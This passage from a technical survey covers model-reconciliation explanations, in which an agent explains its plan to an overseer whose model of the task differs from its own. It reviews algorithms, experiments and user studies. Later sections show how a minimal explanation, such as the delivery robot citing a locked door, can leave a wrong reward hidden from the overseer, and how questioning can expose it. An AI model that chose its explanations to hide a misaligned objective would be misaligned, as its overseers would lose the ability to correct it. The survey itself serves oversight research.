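| Updates in the minimally monotonic explanation | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Time to find it, in seconds | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |

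How much shorter a minimal explanation is depends on the domain. In Rover, the overseer needs to hear one or two facts out of ten, whereas in Logistics she needs to hear nearly everything. Monotonic explanations, which protect against later surprises, are longer than complete ones only in Blocksworld in Chakraborti and colleagues' results, although their rule of thumb is that monotonic explanations are longer. In Rover and Logistics, the two kinds are the same length. Monotonic explanations take much longer to compute than complete ones in Rover but less time in Logistics, where leaving out almost any fact stops the plan from making sense, so the search soon runs out of options.

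Computation time grows quickly with the number of differences. In another set of Blocksworld problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. A person could easily be wrong about a real robot in more than ten ways.

The times in the table already include one shortcut, in which the search first tries updates that concern an action in the agent's plan or in the best plan for the model it has reached. Other updates leave the cost of both plans unchanged, so they can't on their own change which is better. The shortcut cut the time by 29% to 66% in Blocksworld but made little difference in the other domains.

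The search for monotonic explanations has its own shortcut, which ruled out *arm* in the Fetch example. If leaving out a set of facts spoils the plan, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. On four Blocksworld problems with ten differences each, this reduced the number of models to check from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

A more drastic option is to stop looking for the best plan in each model. The approximate version of the search instead accepts a model if it passes three cheaper checks:

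1. The agent's plan works in the model.
2. The plan has become cheaper than it was in $M^H$, or the plan that the overseer expected no longer works.
3. Every action in the plan has a purpose, meaning that it brings about something that a later action or the goal needs, and that no action in between undoes.

An optimal plan always passes the third check, because dropping a purposeless action would lower the plan's cost. But a plan can pass all three checks without being optimal, since the second check may rule out the plan the overseer had in mind but not another plan that costs less than the agent's. This happened on two Logistics problems, where the approximate search returned three updates although the smallest complete explanation had five. It also saved the most time on those two problems, taking 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100. In Blocksworld and Rover it found explanations of the right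 size but was hardly any faster.

In all of these experiments, the simulated overseers were right about the agent's goals and costs.

### Order and timing

The search returns a set of updates but not the order in which to give them, which can matter. If the Fetch robot explains its plan with *torso* and then *tuck*, the overseer will briefly believe that the plan cannot work. Giving *tuck* first avoids this. Zhang and Zakershahrak's progressive explanations are ordered to limit the mental effort each step demands of the listener.

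An explanation can also be shorter if it comes after the robot has acted. Suppose the commander's map shows rubble in a corridor and she watches the robot drive through it. She can infer that the rubble is gone, so the robot needs to explain only why its route was better than the others. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed this possibility in explanations that people wrote for a user study, but the basic algorithm doesn't use it.

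### Logic and probability

Model reconciliation does not depend on the format of planning models. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, describe a version in which the agent and the overseer each have a set of logical statements, $K^R$ and $K^H$. Some conclusion $\varphi$ follows from the agent's statements but not from the overseer's. An explanation is a pair $\langle \epsilon^+, \epsilon^- \rangle$, where $\epsilon^+$ contains statements from $K^R$ for her to add and $\epsilon^-$ contains statements from $K^H$ for her to give up, such that

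$$(K^H \cup \epsilon^+) \setminus \epsilon^- \models \varphi.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that $\varphi$ follows logically. Since $\varphi$ can be any conclusion, the method can explain more than the choice of a plan.

The algorithm first sets aside enough of the overseer's statements to remove any conflict with the agent's. It then picks a small set of the agent's statements and uses a logic solver to check whether the overseer could accept them all and still reject $\varphi$. If she could, the solver adds as many more of the agent's statements as it can without forcing her to accept $\varphi$. The explanation must include at least one of the statements left out, because $\varphi$ does not follow without them. The algorithm next tries the smallest set that contains at least one statement from every group left out so far. It repeats these steps until a set forces her to accept $\varphi$.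 That set becomes $\epsilon^+$, and the statements she must give up to accept it become $\epsilon^-$.

Vasileiou and colleagues extend this to an agent that is unsure what the overseer believes. Each of her statements has a weight, and the probability of a possible state of affairs is proportional to $e^w$, where $w$ is the total weight of the statements that are true in it. An explanation no longer has to prove $\varphi$. It only has to make $\varphi$ more likely, and giving up $\epsilon^-$ has to make $\epsilon^+$ more likely:

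$$P(\varphi \mid \epsilon^+) > P(\varphi) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\epsilon^+ \mid \neg\epsilon^-) > P(\epsilon^+).$$

The worked example uses abstract letters, but it fits the delivery robot. The overseer believes that the caretaker has done his rounds, and that if he has, the corridor is not locked. Each belief has a weight of 2. She has no view on whether loop B is the best route, so the probability that it is best is 0.5. The robot tells her that the corridor is locked and that a locked corridor makes B the best route. If she accepts both statements, the probability that B is best rises to 1. But given her beliefs about the caretaker, the probability that both statements are true is less than 0.1. If the robot also tells her that the caretaker's rounds don't guarantee an open corridor, that probability rises to 0.5.

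The conditions are weak, since an explanation that raises the probability of $\varphi$ from 0.50 to 0.51 can satisfy them. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore also score explanations by how much they raise the two probabilities and by how plausible the statements were initially. Both the logical and the probabilistic versions assume that the agent's statements are true.

### Explaining why no plan exists

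In a hybrid system, some quantities change in steps and others change continuously, as when a warehouse robot moves from one square to the next while its battery runs down. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies model reconciliation to such systems, but for a different purpose. The overseer believes a task is possible, and the agent has to explain why it is not.

In Sarwar's example, a robot has to take a box across a warehouse with 10 units of battery charge. Crossing a square uses 2 units, or 4 if the square has spilled oil on it. The overseer doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles. The method takes one route at a time from the overseer's model, at first ignoring the battery. If the route is blocked in the agent's model, the explanation is the first blocked step, and the overseer rules out every route that uses it. If the route is clear, the method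 checks whether the battery would last in the overseer's model. If it wouldn't, she has no reason to expect that route, so the agent doesn't need to explain anything. If it would, the agent searches its own model for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that can't all hold at once, but could if any one were dropped. In the warehouse, this set shows that the oil is the problem.

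Explaining why one route fails took 0.2 seconds on average, but dealing with every route took about 23 minutes. The check on the overseer's model removed 44% of the routes in the warehouse and 72% in a second example about monitoring water levels. The method has to rule out every plan up to a fixed length, and it doesn't look for the smallest set of updates overall. It also doesn't determine whether a plan that works is the best one, so it cannot replace the standard method for explaining surprising behaviour.

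### Whether people explain things this way

In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues published two studies that tested these explanations on people. Both used the rescue robot whose commander has an out-of-date map.

In one study, students played the part of the robot. Each saw 12 plans, along with the robot's map and the commander's, and explained the plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to make sure that the plan was correct and optimal on the updated map. Another ten had the same task but also had to use as little information as possible. (Five more misunderstood the instructions, and the researchers excluded them.)

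The participants who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps, which amounts to a model patch. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest it happened because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time. Most explanations from the other group were minimally complete. People can evidently produce minimal explanations when asked, but nothing in the study suggests that they do so by choice.

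The study also cannot show that people explain by correcting the listener's model without being prompted, because the researchers had shown participants how to mark up a map and asked them to do it. They acknowledge this priming. They take the rarity of plan patches as evidence that people prefer complete explanations, but they had asked participants for a plan that was optimal on the updated map, which is the definition of completeness. What participants added of their own accord is more informative. Most agreed that the map changes were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient, and many wrote extra comments. Some compared the plan with particular alternatives or worked out the cost of each.

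### Whether people accept the explanations

In the other study, 27 people played the commander in a game with the same 12 maps. The robot proposed a route, and the player decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. Players could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers also warned players that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, though no route in the game was impossible. High scores earned a bonus of up to $10.

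Players who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer, but every route that came with a complete explanation was optimal, so a player who trusted the robot and always answered "optimal" would have done just as well. The plan patches provide better evidence. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both figures), a plan patch showed that the route worked but not that it was the best. Players generally recognised this, which suggests they were checking the explanation against the map.

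These results leave out players who didn't ask for an explanation. When the robot's route was not the best one on the player's map, and so was surprising by the formal definition, players went without an explanation about 40% of the time. They gave up only 5 points by asking, so asking was better than guessing if it raised their chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues think that these players probably failed to spot the better route. They found no sign that players asked less often as they came to trust the robot. Players also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their own map, perhaps because they feared the penalties. The formal test for surprise is therefore a rough guide to when people will question a plan, even on a simple map.

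Most players found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. That trust was justified in this game because the robot's map was always right and it was always trying to reach the place the player wanted. Neither study included a robot with a wrong goal, so they do not show whether people would notice a wrong objective in an explanation, or whether their trust would fall if they did. Players could only call a route optimal, call it workable, or pass, so they had no way to report that the robot was heading for the wrong place.

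## Modelling what the overseer believes

The robot in the rescue game could give each player a suitable explanation because the researchers had drawn both maps and knew exactly where they differed. Outside a game, an agent has only an estimate of $M^H$. The basic method makes four assumptions about the overseer, and one of them is that the agent knows $M^H$.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | How it shows |
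|---|---|---|
| The agent knows $M^H$ | The explanation leaves out a fact she needed or repeats facts she already had | She still objects, or says she knew that |
| She can find the best plan in her own model | She misses a better plan, or can't see why an explanation settles the matter | She accepts a plan that should surprise her, or keeps asking after a complete explanation |
| She and the agent share a vocabulary and a level of detail | An update means nothing to her, or means something else | She asks what a word refers to, or agrees and then acts on a different understanding |
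| She believes every update and absorbs it correctly | The agent corrects its copy of $M^H$, but her beliefs stay as they were | Later explanations that build on this one fail |

An explanation can fail for different reasons that look the same to the agent. Suppose the Fetch robot tells its overseer that moving requires a tucked arm, and she replies that the plan still makes no sense. She may already have known that moving requires a lowered torso, in which case the explanation has made the plan look unworkable. She may also have miscounted the steps, misunderstood "tucked", or not believed the robot. An agent that always assumes it has misjudged what she knows will respond with more facts, which may help only in the first case.

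The agent can't learn $M^H$ by watching the overseer do the task herself. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that her behaviour reflects what she thinks she can do, not what she thinks the agent can do.

### Explaining to every candidate at once

An agent that is unsure what the overseer believes can work with several candidate models. Sreedharan and colleagues mark each doubtful feature $f$ as possible and give it a probability $p(f)$ of being in her model. With $k$ doubtful features there are $2^k$ candidates. The probability of a candidate $M_i$ is a product over the doubtful features:

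$$P(M_i) = \prod_{f \in M_i} p(f) \prod_{f \notin M_i} \bigl(1 - p(f)\bigr).$$

The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the candidates in which it works:

$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{i \,:\, \pi^* \text{ is optimal in } M_i + \mathcal{E}} P(M_i).$$

A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, so it makes the plan optimal whichever candidate is the true one.

In the Fetch robot example, moving has two requirements (*arm* and *torso*), and tucking the arm has an extra effect (*tuck*). Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0 to the overseer knowing *arm*, 0.5 to her knowing *torso*, and 0.2 to her knowing *tuck*.

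| What she already knows | Probability | Optimal after *arm*? | Optimal after *tuck*? | Optimal after both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *torso* | 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *tuck* | 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *torso* and *tuck* | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Robustness** | | **0.6** | **0.5** | **1** |

If the robot treated the most likely candidate as certain, it might settle on *arm* alone and fail four times in ten. The smallest conformant explanation has two updates. (*Torso* and *tuck* together would also work.)

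The robot can avoid testing every candidate by building the easiest and the hardest model that its uncertainty allows. The easiest includes every uncertain effect that could help and leaves out every uncertain precondition, and the hardest does the reverse. Any plan that works in one of the candidates also works in the easiest model, so if the robot's plan is optimal there, no candidate contains a better one. If the plan also works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. After the Fetch robot explains only *arm*, its plan is optimal in the easiest model but fails in the hardest, where the overseer knows *torso* and not *tuck*. With 16 candidates, this shortcut took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for computing a separate explanation for each candidate. With two candidates, it saved no time.

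The shortcut relies on each action having the same cost in every candidate. Sreedharan and colleagues' candidates can differ in preconditions, effects, starting facts and goals, but not in costs. A delivery robot that wasn't sure whether its overseer knew about the scanner payment would need another method.

The same calculation can serve several overseers at once. It treats facts that they all believe as certain and facts that only some of them believe as possible. One conformant explanation then satisfies everyone, so colleagues don't get different accounts of the same plan, but some of them hear things they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues worry that this redundancy will annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

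### Asking first

A contingent explanation, which Sreedharan and colleagues also call conditional, is a policy under which the agent either asks the overseer whether she believes something or tells her a fact, depending on its current uncertainty about her beliefs.

The Fetch robot does best to ask the overseer whether she knows that moving requires a lowered torso (*torso*). If she doesn't, the robot only needs to tell her *arm*, and if she does, it only needs to tell her *tuck*. Either way she hears one update instead of two, but she also has to answer a question, so the robot gains little if questions are as tiresome as updates.

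The wording of a question can also change what the overseer believes. If the robot asks "Do you know that I have to lower my torso before I move?", she learns *torso* from the question. If she answers "no", the robot concludes that she lacks the fact and tells her *arm*. She then has both facts, the combination that makes the plan look unworkable. A neutral question, such as "What do I have to do before I move?", avoids this. The published search assumes that questions leave her beliefs unchanged, yet one of its own examples is a robot asking its commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed.

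An anytime explanation prioritises speed. The agent guesses the answers to its questions, finds an explanation that works if the guesses are right, and then checks them with the overseer. If a guess is wrong, the agent rules out whatever her answer contradicts and continues the search. The Fetch robot might guess that she doesn't know *torso*, settle on *arm*, and check that one guess before giving the explanation.

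Sreedharan and colleagues compared the three approaches on 30 problems, ten from each of the domains they had used before. They made each simulated overseer by removing five features from the agent's model, and made three features doubtful. These are the averages over all 30:

| Approach | Questions | Updates | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 0 | 3.7 | 253 |
| Contingent | 1.6 | 3.0 | 387 |
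| Anytime (first solution) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 20 |

Asking about two questions shortened each explanation by only about one update, so the overseer had more to deal with overall. The clearest gain is in speed, as the anytime search never took more than 30 seconds, while the slowest conformant search took 29 minutes.

The simulated overseers always answered correctly, and their true model was always among the candidates. A real overseer may hold a belief that none of the candidates includes. If she thinks the Fetch robot can throw the block to its destination, she expects a two-step plan, and no combination of *arm*, *torso* and *tuck* will change her mind. The robot's explanation would fail even though its calculated robustness was 1.

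### Overseers who reason imperfectly

Even with an exact copy of $M^H$, the agent can misjudge what the overseer will expect, because people don't always find the best plan. Besides accepting a nearly optimal plan, the agent can accept one that is among the best few in her model. A noisily rational model goes further and gives every plan a probability:

$$P(\pi \mid M^H) = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\beta\, C(\pi, M^H)\bigr)}{\sum_{\pi'} \exp\bigl(-\beta\, C(\pi', M^H)\bigr)}.$$

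Here $\beta$ is how reliably the overseer identifies lower-cost plans. At $\beta = 0$ she expects every workable plan equally, and as $\beta$ grows she increasingly expects only the lowest-cost ones. Inverse reward design uses the same form to model how a person chooses a reward.

For the delivery robot's overseer, corridor A costs 4 and loop B costs 7. With $\beta = 1$, she gives B a probability of 0.05, so she is very surprised to see the robot take it. With $\beta = 0.2$, she gives it 0.35 and may not think to ask why. The formal definition of a surprising plan does not distinguish between these two cases.

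Noisy rationality also changes which explanation looks best. For a perfect reasoner, the locked door and the scanner payment explain the route equally well. For a noisily rational one, the locked door raises the probability of B to 1, because A no longer works. The scanner payment leaves A available at a cost of 4, against 2 for B, so the probability of B rises only to 0.88 with $\beta = 1$, or 0.60 with $\beta = 0.2$. An agent that chose the single update that made its route most probable would therefore always mention the door instead of the scanner. Using the more realistic model of the overseer, it would always hide the wrong objective from her, whereas under the basic method the choice between the two explanations was left to chance.

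The formula treats her errors as random slips that become rarer as the difference in cost grows. People also make systematic errors, such as never considering a detour, and a single number can't represent those. Random noise doesn't account for false beliefs either. If she fails to expect loop B because she thinks the door is open, an agent that attributes this to carelessness will estimate $\beta$ too low and won't discover her false belief about the door.

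Simplifying the task can help with both limited reasoning and missing detail. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest assuming that the overseer's model is the agent's with some facts left out. If nobody has told her about arms and torsos, her version of "move" has no preconditions about them. At the extreme, she knows nothing about the task and thinks every plan will work. When she asks why the robot isn't following her plan instead, the robot adds back just enough facts to show that her plan fails. The Fetch robot could add back the facts about its arm and leave out those about its torso. She then only has to check her plan against this small model, which also helps if she already knew the facts but couldn't work out their consequences.

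This works even if she knows more than the agent assumed. If she has false beliefs about the missing facts, the same update still rules out her plan, but she may also need to ask about particular steps in the robot's plan. The method answers only questions about plans that are impossible in the agent's model. If someone unlocked the corridor door and the delivery robot still took the loop, restoring facts about doors would not explain why.

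### Predicting surprise without a model of beliefs

An agent can also do without $M^H$ and learn directly which explanations stop people being surprised. The 2015 work on explicable plans trained a program on labels that people gave to each step of a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues extend this by collecting the labels after people have heard various messages about the robot. If $\mu$ is the set of all available messages, the program learns a function

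$$\mathcal{L} : \mathbb{F} \times 2^{\mu} \to \{0, 1\},$$

which takes the features of a plan step (an element of $\mathbb{F}$) and a subset of the messages, and predicts whether the step will make sense to someone who has heard them. The agent then looks for the cheapest subset after which every step should make sense. This is still a search for a small explanation, but the learned prediction replaces the planner's test for optimality.

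The program doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs, and it can capture reasoning errors and misunderstood words as well as gaps in knowledge, if these affect the labels. But it needs data from people who resemble the eventual overseer. Ten possible messages have 1,024 subsets, so the program must also generalise from the few subsets that people have heard.

A label of 1 means only that a step no longer seems odd to the person, not that they understand why the robot took it or would approve if they did. If most people stop asking about the loop once they are told about the locked door, the program will learn to recommend that message, and its training will give it no way to distinguish a robot that has a scanner reward from one that doesn't.

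### Letting a language model guess the difference

Language models are another source of guesses about what people believe, since they have learned from a great deal of writing about ordinary situations. Researchers first tried them on the related problem of choosing among the many changes to a planning model that can make an impossible task possible. A search that only counts changes can't tell a likely one from an absurd one, and *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) explored whether a language model could. Caglar's dissertation includes this work and reports tests of GPT-4 on 564 problems in five domains. In some problems, no plan reached the goal, and in others a given plan didn't work. GPT-4 either proposed changes alone or worked before or after a conventional search. Each proposal had to be sound, meaning it fixed the problem, and reasonable.

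The 2023 work lists hallucination, unsound reasoning and a lack of specialist knowledge among the limits of language models at the time. Newer models are far better than GPT-4 on all three. Another limit it lists, the difficulty of tailoring predictions to a particular user, depends less on ability. Even a model that accurately predicts what people generally believe about doors can't tell whether this overseer has heard about this lock unless its input includes some evidence.

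Her question often does. Someone who asks a robot why it can't pick up the green cup evidently thinks that there is a green cup and that the robot can pick up cups. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, from January 2026, builds on this. Its robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. A language model picks out the action and the object from the user's question and compares them with the robot's own data in a fixed order:

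1. Does the robot's database include this kind of object?
2. Can the robot in fact do what the user says it can't?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is the action blocked by an unmet precondition?

The robot takes its explanation from the first check that gives an answer. If the fourth check finds no unmet precondition, the robot says that it hasn't learned the action. It never writes out $M^H$ explicitly.

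The researchers tested parts of the system on 40 simulated conversations, running each one three times. The explanation was right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 78.8% of the time when a precondition was unmet. Many of the errors came from the robot's names for things. Its database listed a kitchen cabinet under a product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92.4%. A shared vocabulary was therefore still necessary, but now between the robot's data and the language model. The language model did considerably worse when given a photograph of the scene instead of the robot's data, so it was not succeeding by common sense alone.

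The system also relaxes the assumption that the user believes what the robot tells them. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the robot corrects its own model. This makes sense when the user can see the drawer. In these tests, when the robot failed to locate an object, it suggested a suitable way to recover 78.1% of the time.

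The method covers only questions about what the robot can't do. The researchers leave it to future work to explain why a plan is the best one and to resolve a mismatch between the robot's goals and the user's. The delivery robot's overseer would ask why it went round the loop. None of the four checks would explain this, because nothing stopped the robot from going that way.

### Whether anyone can check a model of beliefs

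All these methods estimate something that the agent can't observe. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* that in some settings it is better not to make such an estimate. They study handovers, in which one worker leaves a task unfinished and another takes over. When the first worker writes the handover report, nobody may yet know who the second will be, what that person knows or what they will need. Nobody could then verify a model of the second worker's beliefs, and using it to judge the report would add one assumption to another.

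Their system instead reconciles two accounts of the task, the computer's log and the departing worker's notes. It turns both into lists of facts, records which account each fact came from, marks contradictions and removes facts that later events have made out of date. A language model then writes the report from what remains. Bishop and colleagues tested this on 13 half-finished games in which players fetched items and messages for five patients. Because the game recorded the true state of the task, they could score every statement in a report. The reports contained much less misinformation than those a language model wrote directly from the same log and notes, and the researchers estimated that they were about as useful. No second player took over a game, so the study doesn't show whether people would understand the reports.

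The argument is convincing for a reader who doesn't exist yet, but weaker for an overseer who is watching the agent and can answer questions, since her answers and objections are evidence about her beliefs, even if incomplete. The agent also needs $M^H$, not just facts about the world, to choose an explanation. An accurate report on the building would list the locked door along with every other door, and the agent would have no reason to pick out the one the overseer was wrong about. Keeping a record of sources would still help here too, because the agent could note whether the overseer had told it what she believed or it was guessing, and check its guesses before relying on them.

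### Learning from an evaluator who misreads behaviour

So far the agent has modelled the overseer's beliefs to correct them, but it can also leave them unchanged and account for them when it interprets her feedback. Lang and Forré work out when this is possible for an evaluator who rates pieces of an agent's behaviour but may be wrong about what happened.

They suppose that she thinks in terms of features, and that each feature has a fixed value to her. When she looks at an observation $o$, she believes each feature $\omega$ to be present to some degree, $\epsilon(o)_\omega$. Her rating is the sum of these degrees multiplied by the values $R_\omega$:

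$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon(o)_\omega R_\omega.$$

Writing her beliefs about each observation as a row gives a belief matrix $\mathcal{E}$ (not to be confused with an explanation), and her ratings are then $\mathcal{E}R$. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The middle columns of this table are her belief matrix:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
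|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits all four ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

The equations don't always have a single solution. If some reward $R'$ satisfies $\mathcal{E}R' = 0$, adding it to the true reward leaves every rating unchanged. Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as

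$$\mathrm{Amb} = \Lambda\bigl(\ker(\mathcal{E}) \cap \mathcal{V}\bigr).$$

Here $\ker(\mathcal{E})$ contains every $R'$ that has no effect on the ratings, $\mathcal{V}$ contains the rewards that seemed possible beforehand, and $\Lambda$ converts a reward into the value it gives to each piece of actual behaviour. A difference between rewards that doesn't affect the ratings is harmless if it never changes the value of actual behaviour either. Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity by shrinking $\mathcal{V}$. If we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons exactly as much, three of Alice's ratings are enough.

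Another of their examples concerns security flaws in code. Suppose valid code is worth 1 to an evaluator and a security flaw is worth −5. She misses the flaw in a valid program and rates it 1. Someone who knew what validity was worth to her and assumed her rating reflected the actual program would conclude that the flaw was harmless. Modelling her beliefs avoids this mistake, but it can't determine the value of a flaw if she has missed every one so far. The column for flaws then contains only zeros, so her ratings fit any value, including a positive one that would lead an agent to add flaws deliberately. If she then notices the flaw in another valid program and rates it −4, the value must be −5. Her earlier oversight no longer matters, as long as the belief model records it.

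In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of rows in the belief matrix. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many cases, as long as the cases are varied enough and the agent knows what she believed about each.

That last condition is hard to meet, because nobody has a list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true one if it covers the true one. A richer model does this if, for every reward in the true model, it contains a reward that gives the same values to all actual behaviour and the same ratings to all observations. If the richer model also leaves no ambiguity, any reward in it that fits the ratings gives the right values.

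A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so richness alone isn't enough. In their example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid with a button in one square, and the evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower. She cares only about where the hand is relative to the button when it presses. A model with a separate reward for every arrangement of hand and button covers hers. It also allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, which cancel out in everything she sees. Requiring mirror images to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers hers.

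For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. One copy of the model would process everything the agent did, and a second would process only what the evaluator saw. The second copy would have to make the same mistakes as the evaluator, so researchers might instruct it to think like a typical evaluator or take it from an earlier stage of training. They would fit a reward to her ratings using the second copy's activity, then apply that reward to the first copy's activity.

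Lang and Forré had not tested this, and consider imitating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part. A model can answer as a person would without its internal activity reflecting that person's beliefs. Even with a perfect imitation, unless the evaluator had recognised a needless trip past the scanner when she saw one, her ratings could not teach the delivery robot that such trips are bad.

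## Looking for a wrong objective in the explanation

An overseer who watches the delivery robot pass a scanner may see nothing wrong. She is much more likely to object if the robot tells her that it gets a reward of 5 for doing so. An explanation can expose a wrong objective if it includes an update about a goal, cost or reward term that the overseer recognises as something nobody wanted.

She may object to an update because she thinks it is false or because she thinks the reward it describes is wrong. If the robot says that the door is locked and she has just walked through it, she will reject the update as false, and the robot should check the door. If it says that the scanner gives a reward of 5, she may believe it and still object, and then the reward has to change. A system that records only whether she accepts an update would not distinguish these cases. In the second, it would check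 its reward function, find the 5, and repeat the explanation.

### Why the search can stop before it reaches the reward

The robot may never mention the scanner, because the locked door is an equally short explanation and is also monotonic. If the robot cites the door, the overseer may not suspect the reward until someone unlocks the door and the robot still goes round the loop.

The search stops when the plan looks optimal, whether or not the overseer has learned the agent's objective. Splitting each model into a domain and a reward shows when the reward can stay hidden. (Travel costs count as part of the domain here.) Suppose the overseer believes that the agent has the reward she wants, $R^H$. If the plan is optimal in

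$$\langle \mathcal{D}^R, R^H \rangle,$$

which combines the agent's domain with her reward, the agent can explain the plan using facts about the domain alone. This is true of the delivery robot, since a robot with the right reward would also take B while the door was locked.

A minimally complete explanation can leave out the robot's reward even when that reward makes the plan worse. Suppose builders have opened a corridor C, which costs 5, but the overseer thinks it is still closed. A robot with the right reward would take C, but this one takes B because of the scanner. "The door is locked" is still a complete explanation, because B is the only open route she knows about.

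If the plan is not optimal in $\langle \mathcal{D}^R, R^H \rangle$, every monotonic explanation includes at least one reward update. Without one, the overseer could learn every remaining fact about the domain and arrive at $\langle \mathcal{D}^R, R^H \rangle$, where the plan would look wrong again. A monotonic explanation rules this out. In the building with corridor C, the explanation that cites the scanner payment is monotonic, but the one that cites the locked door is not.

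An overseer worried about the objective therefore has a good reason to ask for monotonic explanations, although they can take much longer to compute. They don't help in the original building, where the scanner doesn't make the route worse until someone unlocks the door.

### Asking about the reward

The agent can rank reward updates ahead of others, for instance by counting each one as less than a full update. It will then mention the scanner whenever the scanner and the door would do equally well. The overseer will need a second explanation to learn about the door, but finding the wrong reward is worth that small delay.

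She can also ask what the robot would do if the reason it gave no longer held. Suppose it has told her about the door, and she asks which way it would go if the door were open. The robot plans again and answers that it would still take B. The door can't be its only reason, then, and the scanner is the only other difference. This question can also raise a false alarm, for example if the corridor is both locked and flooded, but another question would reveal that. If she has the key, she can open the door and watch which way the robot goes.

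Both approaches can miss a reward that is too small to change the route by itself. If the scanner gives a reward of 2, the net cost of B is 5. That reward alone doesn't make B better than A, and the door is enough to explain the route. To find such a reward, she can ask for every difference between the robot's reward function and its model of what she believes that function to be.

| What the overseer asks for | If the scanner pays 5 | If the scanner pays 2 |
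|---|---|---|
| A minimally complete explanation | May mention the scanner | Leaves it out |
| The same, with reward updates ranked first | Mentions it | Leaves it out |
| The robot's route if the door were open | B, which reveals another reason | A, as she expects |
| All reward differences | Mentions it | Mentions it |

Even the full list of differences depends on the agent's estimate of $M^H$. If the robot wrongly assumes she knows about the scanner, it will leave the payment off the list. Asking for the whole reward avoids this problem. When the payment is 5, an excuse would also name the scanner, because the robot won't take A until someone both opens the door and removes the payment. All of these requests rely on the agent not deliberately leaving things out.

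### Removing a stated reason from a learned reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single score. The network has no explicit list of terms that people can inspect. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to state why a reward model prefers one response to another, and test whether each stated reason affects that preference.

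Another language model edits the responses, removing the stated feature from the preferred response and adding it to the other one. If the reason is correct, the preferred response's score should fall and the other's should rise. He and colleagues then train the explainer to favour reasons that pass both tests. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's reasons passed both, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Some of the failures may come from the editing, since it is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others.

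He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to identify six preferences that seemed to have little to do with quality. These included preferences for padding, for repeating the user's details and for firmer wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". The team then trained the reward models on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. One model's score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70% to 79%, but the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76%. Ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement for all three reward models. The team had also used a language model to help decide which preferences were suspect, so the result doesn't show that a human overseer would reject the same ones.

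### How much of a reward people can take in

An overseer who asks for the whole reward also has to understand it. Sanneman and Shah argued in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people can teach an agent more efficiently if they see where its understanding of their reward falls short. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they compared ways of explaining rewards.

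The more features a reward had, the less well participants understood it and the harder they found the task. Giving them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information added to their workload. Summaries that grouped parts of the reward were the next most effective approach, and reduced the workload when the reward was complex. But a summary can hide the fault an overseer is looking for. If the robot groups the scanner payment with other terms under "route preferences", she may approve the heading without seeing the term she would have rejected.

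Another approach is to show the reward that the agent expects from each action, broken down by type of reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested bar charts of these rewards and saliency maps, which highlight what the agent is paying attention to, on 124 people. Only the two together significantly improved people's understanding of the agent. A chart for the delivery robot would have a conspicuous bar for the scanner on loop B. But both studies measured how well people understood an agent, and someone can fully understand a reward without noticing that part of it is wrong.

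### Checking the reasons for correct behaviour

The overseer can ask about the reward before the agent does anything surprising. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), a tester questions an agent about situations it already handles correctly. The agent learns a reward from examples of behaviour ranked from better to worse, and several rewards may fit the examples.

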